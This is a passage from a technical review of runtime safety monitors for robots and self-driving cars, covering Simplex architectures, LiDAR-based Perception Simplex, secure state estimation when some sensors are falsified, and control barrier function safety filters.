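Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two. The simple component must also run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design allows for. Yang and colleagues add that the hardware must be reliable, because Simplex isn't meant to tolerate hardware failures. Their proof also assumes that the monitor has the machine's true state and a sound model of how the machine moves.

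An experiment on a real robot shows how much the model matters. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The monitor predicted the robot's next state and switched to the fallback if that state wasn't recoverable. In a simulation with the same equations as the safety proof, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 98.2 cm from its path.

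One-step prediction failed on the real robot, where the largest deviation was between 5.4 and 11.4 metres, depending on the fallback and the curve of the path. With 10 steps the robot still strayed up to 1.11 metres, and only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within the limit in every configuration. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues found the 15-step horizon by trial, so the real robot's safety depends on testing as well as on the proof.

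Protecting against corrupted software is easier. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran a rover's neural network and its monitor on the same chip but in separate virtual machines. Only the neural network's machine had internet access, and only the monitor's machine could command the motors. The monitor used LiDAR distances to divide the space around the rover into zones. It capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second for an obstacle in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second for one in the next, and it stopped the rover for one in the innermost. When the team threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds, the time between LiDAR scans.

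The team also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor capped the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. This is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. The team had kept the side zones narrow to avoid needless stops in a two-metre corridor, and had justified this by the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, which the attack raised to 2. The attack also changed only the network's output and left the LiDAR readings correct.

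### Moving the check to perception

Simplex normally compares controllers, but a car's controller can work correctly and still drive the car into a truck that the perception module missed. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal collisions that had public investigation reports. In three, the automated system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

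The design has two layers. The mission layer is complete self-driving software, in this case Baidu's Apollo 5.0, which uses neural networks to detect objects. The safety layer detects obstacles with Depth Clustering, a classical LiDAR algorithm with no neural network, and compares them with the obstacles the mission layer detected. If the mission layer has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the safety layer applies the brakes.

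The safety layer can be this simple because it doesn't need to tell a truck from a wall. It can also tolerate distance estimates that are too short, since these only make the car slow down early. Estimates that are too long are dangerous, so the team strictly limits that error.

Depth Clustering relies on the LiDAR's beams leaving the sensor at fixed angles, one above another. On a flat road, two neighbouring beams land at different distances but at the same height, so a line between the points they hit is horizontal. If both beams hit the back of a truck, the line is vertical. The algorithm marks an obstacle wherever the angle of this line changes by more than a threshold, which the team set at 10 degrees.

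This makes it possible to prove that the algorithm cannot miss a vertical obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. Let α be the angle of the line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle. The angle of the line between successive points changes from 0 on the road to α, then to 90 degrees on the obstacle. The two changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold.

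The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller for two of them to hit it. The exact minimum height rises and falls as one beam after another passes over the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues therefore draw a straight line that lies on or above the whole curve. The detector always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. As an illustration, let *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres. An obstacle half a metre high is then detectable out to (0.5 − 0.1)/0.01 = 40 metres.

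The bound holds only if each beam returns a signal from the first solid surface it meets and at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to strike it, which means 17 cm at 75 metres for the LiDAR in one public driving dataset. The team extended the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised obstacles, hills and small errors in measured distance. The analysis does not cover the algorithm's later steps, which group points into separate obstacles and remove false detections.

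### From detection range to a speed limit

A car must be able to stop within the distance at which its detector is certain to find an obstacle. If the system takes *L* seconds to react and the car then brakes at *a*, the stopping distance is

*D* = *vL* + *v*²/2*a*

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and 18.75 metres while braking. The obstacle must therefore be detectable at 26.25 metres, plus any safety margin. With the illustrative values of *k* and *b*, anything at least 36 cm high is detectable at 26.25 metres. A 30 cm block is certain to be detected only at 20 metres, which is too close for the car to stop in time.

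Solving the equation for speed gives the limit for a known detection range:

*v*<sub>max</sub> = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

For the 30 cm block, this gives about 12.8 metres per second. The required range grows quickly with speed. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 90 metres to stop, more than the 75-metre range of the LiDAR in that dataset. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and fog to a hundredth. In haze, the resulting range of 7.5 metres would limit this car to about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

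For their simulations, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second for obstacles 0.75 metres high, assuming braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of only 0.01 seconds. These figures imply that the detector is certain to find such an obstacle only within about 21 metres, although the simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres. The assumed delay was optimistic, since the worst computing times they measured for the safety layer add up to about 0.048 seconds. Correcting this lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second. A half-second delay would lower it to about 14.4 metres per second.

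### Tests of Perception Simplex

The team first ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the main LiDAR. An automatic comparison showed that the detector had located 7,402 of them well enough to avoid a collision. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels, and in the remaining 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes. The result is strong, but it depends partly on the researchers' judgement of the difficult cases, and many of the labels mark the same vehicle in successive frames.

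In simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second, starting 10 to 100 metres away. The team made 2,400 runs in three configurations. In the first, Apollo drove without the safety layer. In the second, the car braked from the start, which showed the best that braking could achieve. In the third, the team deleted the vehicle from Apollo's detections and left the safety layer to respond.

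Below the calculated speed limit, the safety layer did as well as immediate braking. Some of these runs still ended in a collision, but only when the car started too close to stop. Above the limit, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate braking, as the analysis would suggest. The safety layer can only brake, so it never got the car past the obstacle.

In a test with a vehicle in the next lane and no injected fault, brief false detections also caused some unnecessary braking, but this had little effect on the car's speed. The test covered only one setup, in which the car started at walking pace. A later study by the same group found that unnecessary braking was a much bigger problem.

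### Letting the two layers cooperate

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce unnecessary stops by letting the layers exchange information in both directions. The safety layer can send the mission layer its reason for rejecting an action, and it can use some of the mission layer's learned outputs.

The mission layer proposes an action *a*<sub>M</sub>. If the safety layer verifies that the action meets its constraints, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer sends back the constraints, such as the position of an overlooked obstacle, and requests a new action. If the new action passes the same test, the car carries it out. If not, the safety layer substitutes its own safe action, in this case braking. In the original Perception Simplex, the car brakes without a request for a new action.

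The chosen action is proven to always meet the constraints, assuming that verification never passes an unsafe action, that a safe action exists in the current state, and that the safety layer is operating under the conditions covered by its designers' proof. This holds because the first two possible actions have passed verification and the third is safe by assumption.

The theorem covers only one step at a time. An action could meet the constraints and still leave the car with no safe action at the next step. To rule this out, the constraints must also require the next state to be recoverable, as in the switching rule of Yang and colleagues. The theorem also doesn't account for the time the mission layer takes to find a new action, during which the car keeps moving.

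Using learned outputs in the safety layer requires more care, because designers normally keep unverified information out of it. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread from one function to another. They allow the safety layer to use a learned function only if no path of arrows connects it to the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition in their car. They exclude functions that feed the obstacle detector because one fault there could cause both the detector and the safety layer to fail. They also exclude functions that depend on the detector, because these would create loops that their analysis cannot handle.

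Suppose lane detection fails. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that this fault makes the car's plan unsafe directly, and *f*<sub>3</sub> the probability that it corrupts the safety layer. Let *f*<sub>2</sub> be the probability that an overlooked obstacle makes the plan unsafe when nothing corrects it. If only the obstacle detector fails, both Simplex designs reduce the risk to zero. If lane detection fails too, the probability of an unsafe plan is

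- *f*<sub>1</sub> with Perception Simplex
- *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> with Synergistic Simplex
- *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> with no safety layer

With *f*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, *f*<sub>2</sub> = 0.9 and *f*<sub>3</sub> = 0.5, these come to 20%, 56% and 92%. The team says that neither design's guarantee covers a double failure and that the new link adds no new way to fail. The first point is fair, but the second seems to conflict with their own formulas. In the older design, a lane error cannot stop the safety layer from braking for an overlooked obstacle.

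The team used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test the link from lane detection to the safety layer, with 10 runs for each combination of car and obstacle position. In every run, the neural network had missed the obstacle. The safety layer braked if the obstacle was in the car's own lane. For an obstacle in the next lane, the Synergistic version only released the throttle.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes finished | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes finished |
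|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. The simulation ended each run at the first emergency stop. A real car might have continued afterwards, but passengers would hardly accept a car that stops for vehicles parked in the next lane. Lane information prevented most of these stops. The runs that finished still took about 15 seconds with either safety layer, compared with 10.5 seconds with the neural network alone.

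The driving model in CARLA cannot accept constraints from outside, so the team tested the request for a new action in a different simulator, nuPlan. The test used 39 routes with an overlooked obstacle in the car's lane. The car finished 29 of them, when the planner changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. Nobody has yet tested both links together in one car.

### What the safety layer doesn't cover

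The guarantee applies only when the mission layer fails to detect an obstacle. In an example from the Perception Simplex study, a deer jumps in front of the car and the mission layer misses it, so the safety layer brakes. If the mission layer then detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and that the safety layer cannot determine which is worse. But the safety layer would not intervene if an attack left the detections intact and corrupted only the planned path.

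The guarantee also requires obstacles to stand still or move away. A person who steps towards the car may leave it too little room to stop.

Neither study included an attacker. In the CARLA experiments, the team recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, which is a sensible way to test the response to a missed detection, whatever caused it. The original design should do well against a printed patch that only cameras can detect, because a pattern of colours doesn't change the distances that LiDAR measures. An attacker who knows about the safety layer could target the LiDAR instead. The Perception Simplex study mentions that extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent a beam from returning, and it explicitly excludes LiDAR spoofing. Hiding true echoes could make the safety layer miss an obstacle, and adding false ones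 could make the car brake on an empty road.

The Synergistic design has another weakness that an attacker could exploit. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent if neither uses the other's output, but they may still process the same sensor data. In the CARLA car, both are part of one neural network. A single pattern might hide a stopped vehicle from that network and also shift the apparent lane boundary, so that the safety layer releases the throttle where it should brake. The arrows in the team's graph don't rule out such a common-cause failure.

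The method is harder to apply to a robot arm than to a car. A car should avoid every solid object on the road, so its safety layer can ignore what the objects are. An arm has to touch some objects, such as a cup, and avoid others, such as a person's hand. Its safety layer must either distinguish between them, which is the kind of recognition that Perception Simplex avoids, or get the hand's position in some other way. A VLA model also may not produce a list of detected objects for the safety layer to check, in which case the layer would have to check the movement itself.

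### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Stopping is usually safer for a car about to hit something, but a balancing robot has no safe resting state. In their other experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and has to be kept upright. The pole falls if the motor stops, so the fallback has to keep balancing it. It does this with a simple formula that turns the measured angles and speeds into a motor command.

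This fallback can rescue the pole only from some states. The team approximated them with an ellipsoid, the set of states *x* for which

*x*<sup>T</sup>*Px* < 1

Here *x* contains the two angles and their speeds, and the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is an instability index, which is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches from the neural network to the fallback. It returns control to the network only after the index falls below 0.1, because frequent switching between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. When somebody pushed the real pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, and the fallback brought the pole back.

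A rigorous monitor would also predict the next state, since one bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery between checks. The team left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. They saw no such failure.

An arm that holds a load has a similar problem. If its motors lose power and it has no brakes, the load drops. Locking the joints prevents this, but a sudden stop can shake the load out of the gripper. Suppose a gripper holds a 2 kg bottle between two fingers, each with a friction coefficient of 0.5. To keep the bottle from slipping, each finger must press with at least

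*F* = *m*(*g* + *a*) / 2μ

where *g* is now gravity and *a* is the rate at which a downward movement slows. At rest, that is about 20 newtons. If the arm stops a downward movement at 5 metres per second squared, the figure rises to about 30. A grip of 25 newtons would hold the bottle still but drop it in an emergency stop. The fallback would have to slow down more gently, and the monitor would have to switch earlier to leave room for this.

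Jäger and colleagues' robot has two fallbacks that steer it back to its path instead of just stopping it. One drives at up to 1 metre per second and can recover from a wider range of states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and recovers sooner. In simulation, starting with the slower fallback and then switching to the faster one let the main controller stray further before the monitor had to intervene. On the real robot, with a 10-step prediction, only this combination broke the 1-metre limit, after the monitor had switched directly to the faster fallback.

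A more capable fallback also needs more information. To brake, the system only needs to know that something is in the way. Steering back to a path requires knowing the robot's position relative to that path, and setting down a bottle requires finding a clear surface. If the arm looks for that surface with the same camera that the patch has fooled, it may put the bottle down on the person's hand.

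## When can a checker tell safe from unsafe if some sensors lie?

A robot is driving towards a wall. One distance sensor reads 10 metres, another reads 4, and only one of them is wrong. If the robot has to stay 3 metres from the wall, its checker can let it continue for now, since both distances satisfy the rule. If it has to stay 5 metres away, the checker can't tell whether the robot has broken the rule. It can let the robot continue and risk a collision, or stop it, perhaps unnecessarily. Better software would not help, because the readings are the same whether the wall is 4 or 10 metres away.

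A third distance sensor shows which reading is correct. If it also reads 10 metres, the wall must be 10 metres away, because a true distance of 4 metres would mean two sensors were wrong. Control theorists have extended this reasoning to machines whose sensors measure different things and whose state changes over time.

### Observability

A system is observable if its sensor readings over time, together with the commands it received, determine its state. Suppose the robot's state is its distance from the wall and its speed. If a distance sensor reads 10 metres and then 9.9 metres a tenth of a second later, the robot must be approaching at 1 metre per second, so this sensor alone makes the state observable. A speed sensor alone is not enough, because it would read 1 metre per second whether the wall was 4 or 10 metres away.

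The theory starts with linear systems, which have the form

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *Ax*<sub>t</sub> + *Bu*<sub>t</sub>

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *Cx*<sub>t</sub> + *e*<sub>t</sub>

Here *x* is the state, *u* the command and *y* the list of sensor readings. The matrices *A* and *B* describe how the machine moves, and *C* describes how each sensor responds to the state. The attack *e* is zero for every intact sensor and can take any value for the others.

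Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *s*-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any *s* sensors. A robot with two distance sensors and a speed sensor is 1-sparse observable, since at least one distance sensor always remains, but it isn't 2-sparse observable, because removing both distance sensors leaves only the speed sensor.

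### Why the limit is 2*q* sensors

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that an estimator can recover a linear system's state despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if any difference between two states eventually shows up on more than 2*q* sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada call this property 2*q*-sparse observability. When *q* = 0, it is ordinary observability.

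The robot with two distance sensors and a speed sensor shows where the factor of two comes from. It approaches the wall at 1 metre per second, which its speed sensor reports correctly. At one-second intervals, the first distance sensor reads 10, 9 and 8 metres, while the second reads 4, 3 and 2. The wall could have been 4 metres away at the first reading, with the attacker falsifying the first distance sensor, or 10 metres away, with the attacker falsifying the second. Both scenarios produce identical readings at every moment, so no estimator can tell them apart. The correct readings for the two scenarios differ by 6 metres on both distance sensors, but the attacker only has to falsify one sensor in either scenario.

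The same construction works whenever two states give different readings on at most 2*q* sensors. Those sensors can be split into two groups of at most *q*. The attacker can then produce readings that fit one state if the first group is corrupted and the other state if the second group is.

To prove the converse, suppose that two different states fit the same readings, each with at most *q* corrupted sensors. Then at most 2*q* sensors are corrupted in one case or the other. The remaining sensors are intact in both cases and give the same readings for both states, so the system isn't observable from them alone. Therefore, if the system stays observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed, only one state can fit the readings.

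The theorem implies that an estimator can never be sure of recovering the state when half or more of the sensors are corrupted, since removing 2*q* of them would leave none. Having more intact sensors than corrupted ones isn't always enough either. The robot above has three sensors and cannot tolerate one false distance reading. Fawzi and colleagues prove that linear systems reach the maximum of just under half for almost all choices of the numbers in *A* and *C*, but real machines are often exceptions. For example, a wheel-speed sensor doesn't respond to the distance from a wall, so its entry for distance in *C* is exactly zero.

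For a state with *n* variables, collecting more readings can increase the number of corrupted sensors that the system can tolerate, but only up to *n* time steps. The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state.

### When several states remain plausible

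If a system fails the 2*q* condition, its checker can still work out which states are possible. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, call a state plausible if it fits the data with at most *q* corrupted sensors. To find these states, software takes every group of *p* − *q* sensors, where *p* is the total number, and looks for states that fit all the readings in the group. If no state fits, it discards the group. The true state is always among those found, because at least one group contains only intact sensors.

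How many states survive depends on the redundancy:

- If the system is 2*q*-sparse observable, only the true state remains.
- If it is *q*-sparse observable but not 2*q*-sparse observable, a finite number of states remain, such as the two possible distances from the wall.
- If it isn't even *q*-sparse observable, infinitely many states may remain. A robot with a single distance sensor that may be false could be any distance from the wall.

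In the last case, the checker also can't detect some attacks. With two distance sensors, their disagreement at least shows that something is wrong.

Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle that can move in any direction on a flat surface. Its state has four variables, listed in order as position and speed along the first axis, then position and speed along the second. Two sensors measure each variable, and the attacker controlled one of the two sensors for each of the first three variables. The true state was (1, 1, 1, 1), but the attacker generated readings for a vehicle in state (2, 2, 2, 1).

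The software found four plausible states: the true one, the attacker's false one, and two that combined the true values for one axis with the false values for the other. It did not find a state that paired the true position with the false speed on the first axis. Position readings have to change at the rate given by the speed, so such a state would have conflicted with more than three sensors. All four had the correct speed along the second axis because the attacker controlled neither sensor that measures it.

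A checker can then insist on actions that are safe for every plausible state, as a safety filter tested on a drone does. But finding those states can take a long time. If three of eight sensors are corrupted, there are 56 possible groups of corrupted sensors, but if 10 of 40 are corrupted, there are about 848 million. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no method solves every large case quickly. A robot with only a few separate sensors avoids this difficulty but has less redundancy.

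### Recovering only what the safety rule needs

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if some controller can stabilise a linear system despite the attack, then an estimator can recover its full state. Stabilising the machine therefore requires the 2*q* condition, whatever controller is used. A checker may need less than the full state to enforce a safety rule. To enforce a speed limit, for instance, it doesn't need to know how far away the wall is.

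A quantity is functionally observable if the readings determine it, whether or not they determine the rest of the state. For the robot and the wall, a difference in speed affects the speed readings and how fast the distance readings change, while a difference in distance alone affects only the distance readings. The table gives the number of corrupted sensors the robot can tolerate.

| Sensors | To recover distance and speed | To recover speed only |
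|---|---|---|
| 2 distance | 0 | 0 |
| 2 distance, 1 speed | 0 | 1 |
| 3 distance | 1 | 1 |
| 3 distance, 2 speed | 1 | 2 |

Tan and colleagues' vehicle has the same property. If the attacker controls only one of its eight sensors, the false states can have the wrong position but not the wrong speed, so the team could design a speed limit that holds against any such attack.

Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (October 2026) applied this idea to the monitor in a Simplex system. The safety-relevant quantity is *Hx*, where *x* is the state and the matrix *H* picks out what the safety rule depends on. Any difference *z* between two states that changes this quantity (*Hz* ≠ 0) must show up on more than 2*q* channels. Other differences can stay hidden because they don't affect safety.

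Al-Eryani proves that a monitor needs exactly this condition to keep the system safe without interrupting the policy while the safety quantity is within its normal range. The proof assumes noiseless readings. To show that the condition is necessary, it also assumes that the policy can steer the system into the hidden unsafe state. In some simulated networks with few actuators, the policy couldn't do this, so the attack in the proof would not have worked.

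The test system was a simulated mobile phone network, not a robot. It had six cells in a ring, and its state was how far each cell's load was from its target. Six channels carried reports from phones, which an attacker might falsify, and two carried counts made inside the base stations. The number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate depended on the safety rule.

| What must stay within its limit | Corrupted channels tolerated |
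|---|---|
| The load of every cell | 1 |
| The load of one cell | 2 |
| The loads of two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| The loads of three cells, adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

The total load does best because the hidden differences raise the load of some cells and lower the load of others, which leaves the sum unchanged. Al-Eryani repeated the calculation for 32 networks of different shapes and sizes. A rule about the total load raised the tolerance in 78% of them, but never in networks where the cells formed a one-way chain.

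The higher tolerance comes with a weaker rule. A network that keeps its total load within limits may still overload one cell, and a robot that obeys a speed limit may still hit someone at low speed. Engineers can use a weaker rule only if it covers the harm they want to prevent.

### What trusted channels change

The 2*q* theorem assumes the attacker can corrupt any *q* sensors. If engineers know that the attacker can't corrupt certain channels, they only have to consider attacks on combinations of the others. If the trusted channels make the state observable on their own, the checker can ignore the rest, however many of them are false. In the wall example, one trusted distance sensor would be enough to resolve the disagreement.

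In the phone network, the base-station counters were the trusted channels. Two counters could not determine the state by themselves, so trusting them did not raise the tolerance above one corrupted channel. Three counters could determine the state, so the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six phone channels if the attacker could not corrupt the counters. If the attacker might control any of the nine channels, it could tolerate only two corrupted ones.

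The extra tolerance therefore depends on the counters being trustworthy. An attacker who can alter them defeats a monitor that relies only on them.

The choice of trusted channels matters as well as the number. With two counters, Al-Eryani found a tolerance of two when they were in adjacent cells, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. The result depends on the shape of the network, so it isn't a general rule about placement. It does show that engineers have to calculate which measurements to protect and can't just spread them out.

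### Forcing the fallback to take over

If a robot needs 5 metres of clearance and has only two distance sensors, the checker protects it, but an attacker can still stop it at any time by making one sensor read 4 metres.

Al-Eryani simulated a similar conflict in the phone network. The attacker controlled two channels, one more than the monitor could tolerate, and raised the real load while hiding the increase. A deviation of 1 or more counted as overload.

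| When the monitor switched to the fallback | Largest deviation | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| When one plausible state, chosen by the attacker, looked dangerous | 52.9 | Never |
| When the plausible states disagreed | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| When any plausible state came too close to the limit | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| The same rule, applied to out-of-date states | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The third rule is the best of these because it cannot miss a dangerous state as long as the true state is among the plausible ones, and it lets the policy run longer than the second. But the monitor needs readings from several time steps, from which it first works out the state at the start of that period. In the last row, the monitor did not calculate how the state had changed since then, so it switched too late.

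Even with the best rule, an attacker can choose when the fallback takes over. The attacker can make a false, dangerous state plausible, as with the 4-metre reading, though more sensors can prevent this. An attacker who can influence the policy, for example with an adversarial patch, can also steer the real system towards its limit. More sensors would not prevent the fallback in that case, because the danger is real and the monitor is right to intervene.

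The hidden attack also requires a very accurate model of the machine. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with errors of 1%, the attack left traces larger than the assumed noise in 92% of 400 random trials. With errors of 0.5%, it did so in 76%. An attacker may struggle to model a robot arm that precisely, especially when the arm carries an unknown load, but engineers can't base a guarantee on that difficulty.

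### From linear systems to robots

A robot arm isn't a linear system, since the effect of turning one joint depends on the angles of the others. The 2*q* condition still holds for nonlinear systems, as Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2015) prove in *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction*. Their argument is essentially the same, with two explanations that fit the same readings. They apply the condition to a model of a four-rotor drone. Checking whether a particular robot meets the condition is harder, because the answer may depend on how the robot is moving.

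*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a vehicle that steers like a unicycle and has five sensors, which measure its two position coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. Any three of them determine the full state, as long as the vehicle doesn't stand still or move only along one of the axes. The change in its position reveals its heading while it moves, but once it stands still, only the heading sensor does, and that sensor's readings may be false. A robot that stops for safety can therefore lose information it needs to start again.

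The attacker spoofed both position coordinates. The vehicle's sensors are redundant enough to narrow its state to a finite set of plausible states, but not always to a single one, which would require each sensor to determine the state alone. With a filter that allowed for all the plausible states, the vehicle stayed in its permitted lane. It left the lane without the filter, while the spoofed readings showed it on course.

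Noise makes the answers less precise. If any group of *p* − 2*q* intact sensors locates the state to within a distance δ, the error without an attack is at most δ. With up to *q* corrupted sensors, Tan and colleagues can guarantee only that each remaining estimate is within 4δ of the truth. The true state lies in one ball of radius δ and the false estimate in another. The balls must overlap, but points on their far sides can be 4δ apart. If δ is 3 cm, the error could reach 12 cm, so a checker that has to keep a gripper 10 cm from somebody's hand would need to stop it at an estimated distance of 22 cm.

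The bound on estimation error that engineers measure in normal operation may be too small during an attack. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) gives a condition under which the normal bound still holds. If a system doesn't meet that condition, a safety guarantee that relies on the normal bound is no longer valid. The analysis covers only linear systems.

Al-Eryani derives a similar result for the safety quantity alone. Its plausible values can differ by at most

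*D* = 2*v* / γ

where *v* limits the total noise over the observation period. The margin γ is the smallest change in the remaining readings, after the worst removal of 2*q* channels, for each unit of change in the safety quantity. In one example, γ was 0.913 and the monitor had a gap of 0.10 between the range in which the policy should run freely and the point at which the fallback takes over. With *v* = 0.03, *D* is about 0.07, which fits into the gap. With *v* = 0.1, it is about 0.22, and the monitor may interrupt the policy for no reason.

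Small errors in the model can also make a system look more robust than it is. Al-Eryani fitted a model of the phone network to 400 samples, with an error of only 0.14% in the matrix *A*. According to the exact mathematical test, the network could tolerate three corrupted channels, but the real number was one. The test counts a difference as visible even if it changes a reading by far less than the noise. Counting only differences above a minimum size gave the right answer. Roboticists also usually fit part of their models to data, so they would need a similar safeguard.

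Two of the theorem's other assumptions are hard to satisfy in robotics. The theorem requires a model of everything in the state, but nobody has equations that predict where a person's hand will go next. Earlier readings are therefore of little use in locating the hand now, and the checker needs enough redundancy at each moment. The theorem also assumes that *C* is correct. If somebody knocks a camera out of position, its readings no longer relate to the state as *C* specifies, even though nobody has falsified them.

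Unstable machines may be especially vulnerable. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) gives conditions under which an attack on both a camera and physical sensors, such as accelerometers, can push a nonlinear system into an unsafe state without triggering any anomaly detector. The risk is greater if the machine diverges quickly without control and if the controller normally corrects errors quickly. A balancing robot fits this description better than an arm that can lock its joints.

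### Why a camera counts as one channel

A 224 by 224 camera image contains 50,176 pixels. If each pixel were a separate sensor, the theorem's limit of just under half would allow about 25,000 false ones, ten times as many as a patch of 50 by 50 pixels can change. The theorem might therefore seem to guarantee the robot's safety against such patches.

A checker can fail to tell safe from unsafe even when most pixels are correct, because most of them contain no information about the object that matters. Suppose a person's hand fills 40 by 40 pixels, or 1,600 in all. If an attacker can alter 2,500 pixels, the theorem requires the hand's presence to show up on more than 5,000. An attacker who makes the 1,600 pixels look like bare table produces exactly the image that the camera would capture if there were no hand. The other 48,576 pixels are correct, but they look the same with or without the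 hand.

The theorem also proves only that some estimator could recover the state, not that the robot's neural network will. Many of the patches used to attack VLA models left the relevant objects in view, so the images still contained the information the task required, but the models failed to use it. A patch that misleads the network can make all its outputs wrong at once, including the positions of the cup and the hand, so the whole camera counts as one channel for a checker that receives only these outputs.

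Several cameras that film the same patch may also count as one channel. Tan and colleagues assume their sensors are independent, and *q* has to include every channel the attacker can falsify together.

Extra neural networks do not help if they all process the same false data. Al-Eryani simulated five software agents that received overlapping sets of channels from the phone network, and a monitor that gave each agent a trust score based on how well it agreed with the others. When one agent made an error, the monitor cut that agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when an attacker falsified the channels, all five agents drew valid conclusions from false readings, and no score fell below 0.48 while the load reached 35 times its limit.

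In the kitchen, if only the camera measures the hand's position, the checker cannot tolerate even one false sensor, because it cannot locate the hand without the camera. Adding a depth sensor that the patch cannot affect would let the checker protect the hand without knowing which device to trust, by stopping the arm whenever either device detects a hand within 10 cm. However, anyone could stop the arm by taping a picture of a hand to the table. To ignore the picture safely, the checker would have to know that the depth sensor is the one to trust, or have a third independent measurement.

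## How can a safety filter choose actions when the state is uncertain?

A safety filter takes the action that a policy proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot in its safe set. When the robot's state is uncertain, the filter can look for an action that is safe in every state that fits the measurements. This works well when the possible states are close together, but there may be no such action if they are far apart, and the filter then has to stop the robot or use another fallback. Any guarantee also depends on an assumed limit on the attacker, such as the largest error they can cause or the number of sensors they can falsify.

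### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Suppose a robot driving towards a wall has to stay at least 0.5 metres away from it. At distance *d*, its safety margin is *h* = *d* − 0.5, and it is safe as long as *h* ≥ 0. A filter that waited until *h* = 0 would have to stop the robot instantly. It can instead let each step use up at most a fixed fraction γ of the remaining margin:

*h*<sub>next</sub> ≥ (1 − γ)*h*

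The function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one action that meets this condition. After *t* steps, the margin is at least (1 − γ)<sup>*t*</sup> times its starting value, so it never falls below zero.

In a step of length Δ*t*, a robot moving at speed *v* gets *v*Δ*t* closer to the wall. The condition therefore sets a speed limit:

*v* ≤ γ*h*/Δ*t*

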